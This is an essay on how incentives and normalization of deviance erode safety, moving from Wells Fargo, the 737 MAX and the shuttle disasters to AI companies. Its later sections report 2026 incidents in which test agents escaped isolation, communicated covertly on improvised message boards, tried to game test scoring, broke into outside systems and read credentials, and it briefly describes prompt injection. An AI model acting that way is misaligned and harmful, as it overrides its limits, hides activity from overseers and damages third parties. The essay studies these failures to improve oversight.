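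These results do not quite refute the original study, because the banks that took part may have been unusually honest. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), the researchers approached 27 institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Banks that feared a bad result had good reason to refuse. Studies of culture inside AI companies will have the same problem, since the companies that let researchers in may be those with the least to hide.

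On balance, there is only weak evidence that just thinking about their job can make honest people dishonest. Targets that staff must meet to keep their jobs are a much stronger form of pressure.

### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

For years, the American bank Wells Fargo pressed its branch staff to sell customers more and more products, such as current accounts and credit cards. Staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for, forged signatures, and moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look genuine. In a settlement, the bank admitted that its onerous sales goals had led thousands of employees to break the law (US Department of Justice, *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, 2020). The managers in charge of the branches had known of such practices as early as 2002.

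Wells Fargo's independent directors had already published their own investigation, the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees, and its chief executive, John Stumpf, had blamed the misconduct on a few bad employees. The directors concluded that the sales model was the root cause.

Their best evidence is how misconduct changed over time. As the goals became harder to meet, allegations against staff rose fairly steadily from 2007 to late 2013. The share of new accounts into which customers paid more than a token sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. After the bank began to slow the growth of its goals in 2013, allegations fell, and by 2016 customers were paying into more than 95% of new accounts. The problem had grown for six years while dismissals rose, though dismissals should have reduced it if a few dishonest people had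 been the cause. However, the bank also began to watch its branches more closely in 2013, so easier goals may not explain all of the improvement.

Staff who had broken the rules blamed pressure from managers more often than the hope of a bonus. Many feared dismissal or a stalled career, and in Los Angeles and Arizona some senior bankers called subordinates several times a day to ask about sales. Being "paid to look away" should therefore include looking away to keep a job.

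Some regional leaders objected, telling their superiors that the goals were too high and produced accounts that nobody needed. The managers in charge of the branches refused to change the sales model, and for years the goals became even harder to meet. The fourth premise, that staff views change decisions, failed here, and hiring more people like these leaders would not have fixed that.

American Banker's *Report that cleared Wells Fargo board of misconduct gets a second look* notes that the law firm that conducted the investigation was also defending the directors in a shareholder lawsuit. This is a good reason to doubt the report's findings about the directors, but a weaker reason to doubt its findings about the sales goals, because the bank later admitted much the same to the government.

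Stumpf is a good example of sincere but convenient reasoning. He had championed the sales model for decades, and the directors describe him as an optimist who refused to believe that it was seriously flawed. He had surveys showing satisfied customers and employees, and he knew that most staff were behaving properly, so he could go on believing what he wanted to believe without lying.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

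Boeing's 737 MAX shows how commercial pressure can affect what a company accepts as evidence of safety. The aircraft had a new flight-control system that could push its nose down automatically. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) says that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many of the safety activities surrounding this system. Boeing argued to regulators that the system had already worked well in a military tanker, the KC-46. But the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

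The argument about the tanker had some merit, since a good record in one aircraft is some evidence about another. An engineer with plenty of time and nothing at stake would probably have asked what had changed. One who was behind schedule might not have had time to ask, and one who badly wanted the argument to hold might have thought the question unnecessary. The company's argument would have looked the same in each case, so outsiders cannot tell from the argument alone which pressure affected the engineer.

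### Shares, growth and deadlines at AI companies

Anthropic's share price is now public. Nolan reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, and closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month. A hypothetical engineer with $5 million of shares would lose $50,000 if a delayed launch lowered the price by 1%.

Owning shares in an AI company gives an engineer little reason to keep quiet about a faulty test, because one report will rarely delay a launch, let alone move the share price. Wells Fargo's sales goals, by contrast, gave each banker a personal reason to cheat. The closest equivalent in an AI company would be a promotion system that rewards people for launching on time. Shares matter more for the executives who decide whether to delay a launch, and they give everyone who holds them a reason to hope that the company's strategy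 is right.

Some Anthropic employees have pledged part of their shares to charity, which makes greed a less likely motive but does not remove the incentive to protect the share price. Someone who plans to spend the money on saving lives may mind a fall in the price even more than someone who plans to buy a house.

The pressure also predates the listing. Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, recalls a paralysing "fear-greed complex" at Anthropic three years earlier. The title suggests that Vendrov is not hostile to the company, which makes the recollection more credible, though it is only one person's account.

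Anthropic's growth to more than 5,000 staff has probably made their motives more mixed. People who joined before it had a product were taking a risk on an idea, while recent recruits could also be attracted by pay, prestige or the prospect of a stock market listing. This may make the staff less devoted to safety on average. But people who regard Anthropic as just an employer may find it easier to admit that it is wrong.

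Time pressure is harder to judge from outside. Kroll and colleagues list relentless rush work among the conditions for disaster that are widespread in information technology. They also argue that incentives move effort from safety to new functions, because safety work seems to add cost and delay. Competition makes this worse, since a tester who wants another week must ask for it while a rival company is preparing its own release. The number of days testers have before a launch and the number of alerts each reviewer handles in an hour would be better evidence of how carefully a company tests than statements about its values.

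### When staying ahead looks like a duty

Zarkesh worries most about the altruistic argument for keeping Anthropic ahead even at some cost to safety, which neither greed nor hurry explains. The letter traces how this reasoning may have changed the company's strategy. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. Zarkesh also blames competition for the end of the company's promise to pause on its own, and for its reversal of a decision to drop "zero data retention", an arrangement under which an AI company does not keep business customers' data.

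On this account, Anthropic also has a reason to think badly of its rivals. It justifies pushing ahead largely by saying that it does not trust others to lead, and that justification weakens as OpenAI looks more trustworthy. Staff also have a personal reason to resist doubts about the justification. Zarkesh was proud of the work and found the thought that it might have made the world worse deeply unsettling.

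A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why a company's opinion of its rivals matters so much. Suppose two companies are equally likely to build the most powerful AI first, and the chance of disaster is 10% if the more careful one does. The careful company can skip a safety delay, which raises its chance of being first from 50% to 60%. Skipping the delay also leaves everyone less time to prepare, which adds one percentage point to the risk whoever wins. With these numbers, skipping it lowers the overall risk only if the chance of disaster under the rival was already above 20%.

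| Risk of disaster if the rival is first | Total risk if the careful company delays | Total risk if it skips the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 12.5% | 13% |
| 20% | 15% | 15% |
| 30% | 20% | 19% |

Someone who puts the rival's risk at 15% should want the delay, while someone just as altruistic who puts it at 30% should want to skip it. Nobody can measure the rival's risk, so the decision depends on an estimate that loyalty, pride and office gossip can easily affect.

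The outcome is worse if the staff of both companies reason this way, each believing the other company is the dangerous one. Both then skip their delays, and neither gains a lead. If each skipped delay adds a percentage point of risk, the total risk rises by two points. The staff may all be sincere, but everyone would be safer if they were a little less sure of their own virtue.

Anthropic's rivals seem less different from it than its staff might assume. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing towards AI that improves itself risky, and favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Such statements are easy to make, and Zarkesh warns that each company's preferred rules will probably suit its own interests. Still, Zarkesh found it harder to dismiss the possibility that Anthropic was doing harm after learning that competitors shared many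 of Anthropic's fears.

### The case for staying in the race

Anthropic's reply is the "race to the top" its spokesperson described to Nolan, in which AI companies compete on safety. If customers prefer safer products and researchers prefer safer employers, rivals will have to copy Anthropic's precautions to keep up.

This argument gives even a very cautious person a reason to want Anthropic to sell a lot of AI. A company needs customers to show that safety is good for business, and it needs strong models to test whether its safeguards work on them. Success also gives it influence over policy. Zarkesh accepts that a competitive position has value, and credits Anthropic with setting precedents on safety and transparency, publishing useful research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), and working with politicians on regulation.

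Outside observers disagree, and some have mixed views themselves. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for taking bold stands that required substantial sacrifice and for having a relatively strong safety culture, but considers that culture inadequate. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

The "race to the top" has a weakness because rivals can copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safeguards. If Anthropic releases a powerful model with excellent precautions, a competitor may respond by improving its own precautions, bringing forward its next model, or both. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has accelerated the race by advancing the frontier and pressuring OpenAI and Google, and that Chinese developers have gained by training on its models' outputs. Commercial success can therefore give Anthropic influence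 while making the problem more urgent.

### How to tell whether staff are reasoning honestly

Anthropic's admirers and critics can each explain most of what the public has seen. When the company delays a training run, admirers credit its good values, while critics can say that the delay required little sacrifice. When it weakens a promise, critics see self-deception, and admirers see a hard choice made to keep its influence. Better evidence would come from cases in which the two explanations predict different things.

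The direction in which the company changes its mind can suggest whether incentives are affecting its judgment. People who follow the evidence should not be able to predict which way their next revision will go, because if they could, they should revise their view now. The changes in strategy that Zarkesh lists all favoured going faster, which looks suspicious. But Zarkesh chose the list, and the letter also mentions the delayed training run and the researchers moved to safety work, which favoured caution. The evidence may also have favoured speed for a while, for example if rivals became strong enough that holding back would no longer have slowed anyone else.

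A record of rejected proposals would be more informative. Outsiders hear about delays that Anthropic agreed to, but seldom about requests from staff that it rejected. The outside evaluators who now work inside the company could count both and note how much each delay would have cost. If the company accepts only delays that cost little, its good intentions have little effect when they matter most.

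Researchers could also test staff directly by giving employees a detailed report of a safety incident, telling a random half that it happened at Anthropic and the other half that it happened at OpenAI, and asking how serious it was. If staff judge by the evidence, the two groups should give similar answers. If Zarkesh is right, those told it happened at OpenAI should judge it more harshly. Repeating the test with people who have no shares, and with people who have left, would help separate the effects of money from those of loyalty.

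Testing the "race to the top" argument requires evidence from Anthropic's rivals. If they adopt a safeguard soon after Anthropic does, and before any law requires it, that supports the argument. Researchers would also need to check whether rivals spend less time testing their own models after each Anthropic release.

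## Normalization of deviance: how competent teams come to accept warning signs

Careful people can lower their standards over several years, in steps so small that each one seems sensible. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The book is about why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 after engineers had warned against it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

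### What the term means

Deviance here means a departure from what a design or rule calls for, such as damage to a part that should never be damaged. People normalize it when they examine the damage, decide it is tolerable, and come to expect it. They then compare the next, slightly worse case with the last one instead of with the original design. In a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan writes that NASA's engineers and managers together came to define the situation in a way that "allowed them to carry on as if nothing was wrong".

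Normalization of deviance differs from misconduct, in which people know they are breaking the rules. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan chose Challenger because it looked like a typical example of misconduct, with managers who had knowingly gambled. She reviewed material that included 160 interviews from the official inquiry and 122,000 pages of NASA material, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She concluded that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and had consistently followed it. Her conclusion is more credible because she had expected to find misconduct.

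Carelessness is also different, because careless people do not look for problems, whereas NASA's engineers measured the damage after flights, ran tests and wrote long analyses. Groupthink is harder to rule out. In this theory, from the psychologist Irving Janis, members of a group keep quiet about their doubts to preserve harmony. Astronomy reports that groupthink was the dominant explanation of Challenger until Vaughan's book appeared. When a group normalizes deviance, by contrast, people can voice their doubts openly, and their colleagues answer with an analysis that convinces everyone but turns out to be wrong.

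Vaughan attributes the drift to a view of the damage that engineers and managers came to share, pressure to keep launching, and the loss of information between levels of the organisation. In a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *The Challenger Launch Decision Quotes*, she writes that the shared view alone was not enough to explain what happened, and that it persisted because of the launch pressure and the lost information.

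### How O-ring damage became acceptable

Each shuttle had two solid rocket boosters, which were steel tubes built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, each about 0.28 inches thick, sealed each joint to keep burning gas inside, with the second as a backup. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center oversaw the work. Neither organisation expected hot gas to touch the rings. The table is based on the account of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the disaster in 1986.

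| Date | What engineers found | What Thiokol and NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Under pressure, the joint opened slightly instead of closing | Thiokol expected no serious problem and kept the design |
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring on the second flight | The review before the next flight did not mention it |
| December 1982 | Tests had confirmed that the backup ring might not seal | Marshall reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, and NASA then waived its rule requiring one |
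| February 1984 | Two joints had damaged rings after one flight | They calculated a maximum possible depth of damage and flew on |
| January 1985 | After the coldest launch yet, with the rings at 53°F, soot had passed a first ring and heat had reached the second | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| June 1985 | A first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup was damaged too | Marshall put a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

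Under the 1984 decision, damage that violated the design became acceptable within a limit. Engineers calculated that gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring with a 0.095-inch cut had sealed in a laboratory test, which left a margin of about 5%. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the later loss of another shuttle, compares NASA's growing record of past damage to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold ever larger departures from the design.

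The reclassification in 1982 should have made NASA more cautious, since it put the joint in the agency's most serious category. But launches continued, several managers still believed that the backup would work in all but the worst cases, and some documents kept the old label for years. The Columbia board's report wrongly states that NASA moved the joint into a less serious category.

One precaution made the damage more frequent. Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the joints to check that the rings sealed. The air could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings, letting hot gas through. As technicians raised the pressure in the joints around the nozzle, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56%, and then to 88%. Engineers understood the connection but accepted the extra damage because a weaker test could miss a ring that did not seal, which was a reasonable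 decision when considered alone.

The damage found in June 1985 was almost twice the calculated maximum of 0.090 inches. Managers explained that the calculation applied only to rings that had sealed, and that a weak leak test had missed this ring's failure to seal. Their explanation had some merit, but it did not restore everyone's confidence in the calculation. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, later asked why the failed analysis of one joint had not made managers doubt their similar analysis of the others.

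### Pressure to launch and structural secrecy

Vaughan calls NASA's habit of weighing safety against cost and schedule a "culture of production". A passage quoted by SuperSummary describes such compromises as "normal and non-deviant for managers and engineers alike". Many staff at Wells Fargo knew that opening fake accounts was wrong, whereas at NASA flying with known faults was part of ordinary engineering. Vaughan's later essay *System Effects* explains that many parts of the shuttle had anomalies on every mission, so damaged O-rings did not stand out.

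NASA stopped launches, sometimes for months, when a fault such as bad wiring could clearly lead to the loss of a shuttle. Pressure therefore did harm mainly by affecting how people classified problems. Once they had called O-ring damage acceptable, nobody had to delay a flight for it, and the engineers working on a permanent fix struggled to get help. In October 1985 one of them, Robert Ebeling, began a report to his superior with "HELP!" and complained that others at Thiokol were delaying the work "by every possible means".

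Structural secrecy occurs when the way an organisation divides work and reports upward keeps information from decision-makers, even though nobody is hiding it. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page briefing at Marshall included a warning that low temperatures made leaks past the first ring more likely. Later in February, NASA's top-level review received a single chart on the subject, which listed the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature. People who shorten a briefing decide what to leave out based on what they already think is important.

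Some of the secrecy at NASA went beyond this. Marshall broke NASA's rules by not telling the next level of management about its launch constraint. The Presidential Commission's chapter on the launch decision also criticised Marshall's managers for tending to keep serious problems to themselves. Vaughan's picture of an organisation that followed its own rules is therefore incomplete.

### The night before the launch

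On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit before Challenger's launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers asked for a teleconference with NASA managers. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, argued that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. In a bench test the year before, a rubber ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it had lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

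Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, rejected the reasoning. George Hardy, another Marshall official, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but he would not launch against it. The managers also had evidence for their view, because soot had leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. They asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he could not.

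Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol recommended the launch. Lund later testified that contractors normally had to prove that a booster was ready to fly, but that night they had tried to prove that it would fail and had been unable to.

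When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke. This fits groupthink better than the rest of the story does, although Boisjoly said he kept silent because he had already given his opinion and considered the final decision to be management's right. According to the Presidential Commission's chapter on safety staff, nobody had thought to invite a safety representative. The launch director and the two most senior shuttle officials never heard about Thiokol's objections.

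The flight records contained better evidence about temperature than anyone used. Managers looked only at the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather. The commission later added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. Challenger's rings were at about 31°F at launch.

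### The same pattern at Columbia

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The shuttle's designers had not intended foam to hit it, but foam had done so on many earlier flights. NASA already expected to replace damaged tiles after each mission, so staff came to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

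In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit a shuttle booster. Managers classified the strike as less serious than earlier foam losses from the same part of the tank. They set the response deadline for after the next launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight.

NASA had made many of the changes that the commission recommended after Challenger. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had undone them over time, partly because government pressure to save money led NASA to give contractors more work while cutting the staff who oversaw them. The two accidents were 87 missions apart, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*. The board concluded that retirements, resignations and transfers would not solve NASA's problems. In its concluding recommendations, it also said it expected the vigilance that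 followed Columbia to fade.

Columbia is strong evidence that new people and new procedures do not permanently prevent this kind of drift. It is weaker evidence for Vaughan's theory as a whole, because *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that she wrote most of the board's chapter comparing the accidents. An independent researcher might have emphasised other similarities, or more of the differences. For example, the board found no trail of increasingly worried memos about foam like the one engineers left about the O-rings.

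### The engineers who saw the danger

In Vaughan's account of Challenger, judgment itself had drifted. Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, held instead that engineers had seen the danger but lacked the power to stop managers from overruling them.

McDonald kept arguing with NASA's managers during and after Thiokol's private discussion. He told them that if something went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. The commission largely sided with the engineers and concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position "in order to accommodate a major customer".

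Evidence from well before that night also supports their account. In January 1979 the Marshall engineer Leon Ray called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable" in a memo sent under his superior's signature, and the commission found no reply to it. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned a Thiokol vice president in writing that the joint could fail and kill people. By December, Ebeling was telling colleagues that Thiokol should ship no more boosters until the joint was fixed, though he later admitted that he had not told "the right people".

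But the engineers had taken part in the drift too. Boisjoly testified that his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions had been tests showing a good seal in the first fraction of a second. In December 1985, McDonald himself asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. When the commission asked the engineer who had drafted the request why he wanted to close it, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it."

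Each account best explains a different period. Vaughan's explains most of 1981 to early 1985, when nearly everyone found a reason to keep flying. By the summer of 1985 some engineers were seriously alarmed, and on the night before the launch they clearly lacked power. The earlier drift also weakened their position, because once people had classified the damage as acceptable, research on cold weather had low priority. The engineers therefore went into the teleconference without the data that might have persuaded their managers.

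### Why the remedies differ

If judgment drifts, giving engineers a veto does little good, because they will not use it against something they consider safe. The organisation needs people who have not spent years getting used to the problem. Outsiders can compare the current damage with the original design and look at all the incidents together, whereas NASA's staff examined them one at a time, often with several trouble-free flights in between.

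If engineers judge a risk correctly but have no power to act on it, another review may only produce another warning for managers to reject. The engineers need the power to stop a launch, or a way to reach someone who has it. Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard at about 5 a.m. on launch day that the engineers' concern had been resolved. He later testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of them opposed the launch. Kroll and colleagues argue that dissenters need protected channels, standing and a real ability to affect decisions, as well as permission to disagree.

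Of the five premises, Vaughan's account mostly concerns whether staff notice a hazard, while Boisjoly and McDonald's concerns whether the staff's view changes the decision. An AI company that confused the two could choose the wrong remedy. For example, if its engineers have grown used to agents probing the edges of their test environments, they won't report it to a hotline for concerns, and executives may take the lack of reports as good news.

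### Telling drift from learning

Accepting an anomaly is sometimes right. An engineer who learns that a certain kind of scratch is harmless should stop worrying about it, and a company that halted work over every anomaly would finish very little. After a disaster, people can easily pick out the anomaly that mattered and forget the many others that seemed just as important at the time.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette because each lucky escape made the next flight seem safer. The Columbia board objected that this comparison is possible only in hindsight, because a player knows that the next shot may be fatal, and NASA's staff did not see their decisions that way. The objection is fair for the early flights but less so for the second half of 1985, when Boisjoly had put the risk of losing a shuttle in writing.

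A bigger problem is that researchers study Challenger and Columbia because they ended in disaster, and few people write books about anomalies that NASA accepted without harm. Suppose, for illustration, that NASA accepted 1,000 anomalies and two of them destroyed shuttles. Acceptance alone would be a very poor predictor of disaster. To find out which kinds of acceptance are dangerous, researchers would need a list of all the accepted anomalies, compiled by people who didn't know how each turned out.

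A clean record is weak evidence here too. If every shuttle flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 38% chance that all 24 flights before Challenger's last would end safely. None of those flights had launched with the O-rings below 53°F, so they gave little indication of what would happen at 31°F.

Learning is easier to tell from drift when a team writes down in advance what result would prove it wrong. Thiokol's engineers did this, perhaps without intending to, when they calculated that damage could not exceed 0.090 inches. Until June 1985, a reasonable person could have seen their growing confidence as learning. After they found damage of 0.171 inches, the cautious response was to stop flying until they understood all the joints, and someone could have recommended this without knowing what would happen to Challenger.

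### Trusting unreliable AI agents

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes an essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI. Rehberger argues that companies treat language models' output as reliable even though the models do not consistently follow instructions. Companies let agents take actions that could have serious consequences, and most of the time nothing goes wrong. Over time they become less cautious or stop having people check the agents' work, because "it worked last time".

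Rehberger is particularly concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page. A good record is even less reassuring here than it was for the O-rings, because an attacker, unlike cold weather, searches for the weakest point. A million uneventful runs are good evidence that an agent rarely makes a certain kind of mistake in ordinary use, but they are almost no evidence about an attack that nobody has tried yet.

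The essay stretches Vaughan's concept a little. NASA had written requirements, so she could compare the damage with what the design allowed. Many AI companies have never specified how often an agent may misbehave, which makes it hard to say what they are deviating from. Agents have also become more capable, so checking them less often may sometimes be reasonable. Rehberger describes a plausible danger, but in the passages Willison quotes, he does not trace decisions inside any company the way Vaughan did at NASA.

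AI companies could supply that evidence from their own records. Reducing human checks would look like learning if a company did it only after its agents had passed tests with pass marks set in advance, including tests by skilled attackers, and like drift if it did so because reviewers were overloaded and nothing bad had happened lately. The records should also cover alarms that staff dismissed, such as those at OpenAI before its agents broke out of tests in 2026, and the reasons staff gave at the time.

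## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests

OpenAI has published part of such a record for one accident. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking skills of two of its models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent research model that it never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, gives each AI agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks it to break in. Hundreds of agents instead got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

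OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

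Nobody at OpenAI wanted this to happen, but staff had seen parts of the problem three times before the attack. Each time, the work continued or soon resumed.

### What staff knew and decided

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026.

| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI has not said |
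| June 27 | Responders traced an alarm to agents in a hacking test, which were using the message board and an internal software store to move through the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage the night before, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of the software store | They took it offline, revoked the agents' login details and blocked the flaw, and tests resumed on July 7 |
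| July 11–13 | Apparently nothing | Tests continued while agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | An alarm showed odd activity involving the software store | Staff began stopping the tests, and a day later connected them to Hugging Face |

Staff may have misjudged the facts, lacked the power to act on them, never received them, or had no procedure to follow. The most likely failure differs from one date to the next.

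Somebody noticed the problem in May, so the argument's second premise held. OpenAI has not published what the team concluded, whom it told, or whether it could have stopped the work, so the failure could have been any of the four. The delay probably did harm. The agents that set up a new message board in July had been trained while the first one was in use, and OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the research model's training runs. If staff had closed the first message board in May, the model might never have learned to communicate this way.

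The decision on June 27 looks most like a failure of judgment, because the responders had traced the alarm to its cause and knew that the agents were doing things the test did not call for. But a hacking test produces activity that looks like hacking, so the alarm may have seemed less strange than it would have elsewhere. Agents had also obtained administrator access the day before, and OpenAI has not said whether the responders knew this. It is also unclear who had the authority to stop the test, since the on-call staff only "advised".

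OpenAI has since changed the procedure so that staff who receive a severe alert can end the experiment themselves. The company also expects the teams involved to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under this rule, the responders of June 27 should have stopped the test, because their alarm was real. The rule also puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas in the teleconference before the Challenger launch, engineers had to show that the booster would fail.

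Stopping that one test would probably not have been enough, though. The repairs of July 5 and 6 went further by wiping the message board, but agents had created another by July 8. A pause in June would have helped only if staff had used it to find out what the agents had been doing and why.

On July 5, the responders did much of what good security staff should do. They treated the break-in as serious, made repairs within two days and told the software's maker about the flaw. The main failure was in sharing information. OpenAI writes that the message board's existence, and the significance of the agents' communication, were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May.

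This closely resembles what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, but OpenAI's sentence allows two explanations. If the leaders never heard about the board, the company needed better reporting lines. If they heard about it but thought it was only a curiosity, better reporting would not have helped, and the company needed someone in the discussion who understood how agents behave.

The decision to resume testing is the hardest to assess. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the broader implications of the message board and the internet access were "not yet understood" at the time. Agents reached the internet again within about a day. The company has not said who approved the restart or whether anyone wanted to wait. It now plans to specify who may approve one, which suggests that this had been unclear.

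For the next 11 days, staff had little opportunity to exercise judgment, because nobody seems to have known that anything was wrong. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning that its models produce as they work, mainly when staff used them for coding and much less in research tests. It believes that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its detection methods using what it learned from this incident, so they should do well on it, and a new kind of misbehaviour will be a fairer test.

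Even after the alarm on July 19, staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI itself. Sabin (2026) points out in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that these included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

Staff repeatedly noticed the hazard, but this did not lead to a decision to address it. Hiring more observant people would therefore have helped little. More insistent people might have helped, but only OpenAI knows whether anyone pressed for action.

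### Drift or something simpler

This may have been normalization of deviance. Staff saw three warnings in six weeks, and until July none had led to any known harm outside the company. Cheating by models was also familiar. OpenAI describes it as a common problem in training and notes that a good agent should sometimes find a shortcut. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. If staff already knew this in June, they may have come to regard the boards as a quirk, but they may have learned it only from the investigation in August.

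However, people can only normalize a problem they have seen, and different groups at OpenAI seem to have seen different parts of this one. The leaders who handled the July 5 break-in could not have grown used to a message board they did not know about, and their staff treated the break-in as an emergency. Normalization could explain only the on-call staff's advice on June 27, and we would have to guess what they had seen before.

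Novelty explains more. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, so on-call staff had no earlier case to compare it with. But a METR report published in May, with OpenAI's participation, had described agents escaping from test environments and trying to cover their tracks. Novelty is therefore a good excuse for missing what the message board meant, but a poor one for letting work continue after agents had reached the internet without permission.

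The isolation was also weak. Agents in supposedly separate tests shared one software store and one set of login details, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. This explains how the agents got out. Stronger isolation might not have contained them for long, since researchers told Axios that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). But weak isolation does not explain why work continued after staff had seen agents get past it.

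The lack of a clear stopping rule explains that best. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to significant gaps in monitoring and governance. Many of OpenAI's remedies also concern who must be told about an alert, who may stop a test and when they must stop it. The remedies are limited evidence of the cause, because a company can announce new rules after any accident, whatever led to it.

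OpenAI already had a policy that required it to pause development of models that crossed a capability threshold, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that safety experts thought its models might have done so. But a policy for executives on when a model has become too capable does not help an engineer decide what to do about a strange alert in the next half hour.

OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing how its staff handled earlier alarms from hacking tests. If they used to halt the tests but gradually stopped doing so, that would be good evidence of drift. If they had never halted one, it is more likely that nobody had told them when to.

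### Similar incidents at other companies

Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their own models had also hacked real systems during tests, as Sabin reports. Google confirmed similar intrusions in September, according to The Indian Express. So at least four companies with quite different reputations for caution had similar accidents within a few months.

Anthropic's case is useful because its staff seem to have made different mistakes. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. A separate firm, Irregular, operated the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, carried on after concluding that it had probably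 reached a real system.

Several people at OpenAI knew that something was wrong, but the tests went on. At Anthropic, the main problem seems to have been that nobody knew the connection was open. Both companies tested their models' hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards off, and relied on isolation that turned out to be flawed. A careful engineer at either company could have done this with a clear conscience, because it was a normal way to find out how dangerous a model was.

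*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a summary of METR's May report, suggests that the problem extends beyond hacking tests. METR found that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to run without human knowledge or permission. This is further reason to suspect a shared cause, such as fast-improving agents combined with light supervision, rather than unusually careless staff at one company.

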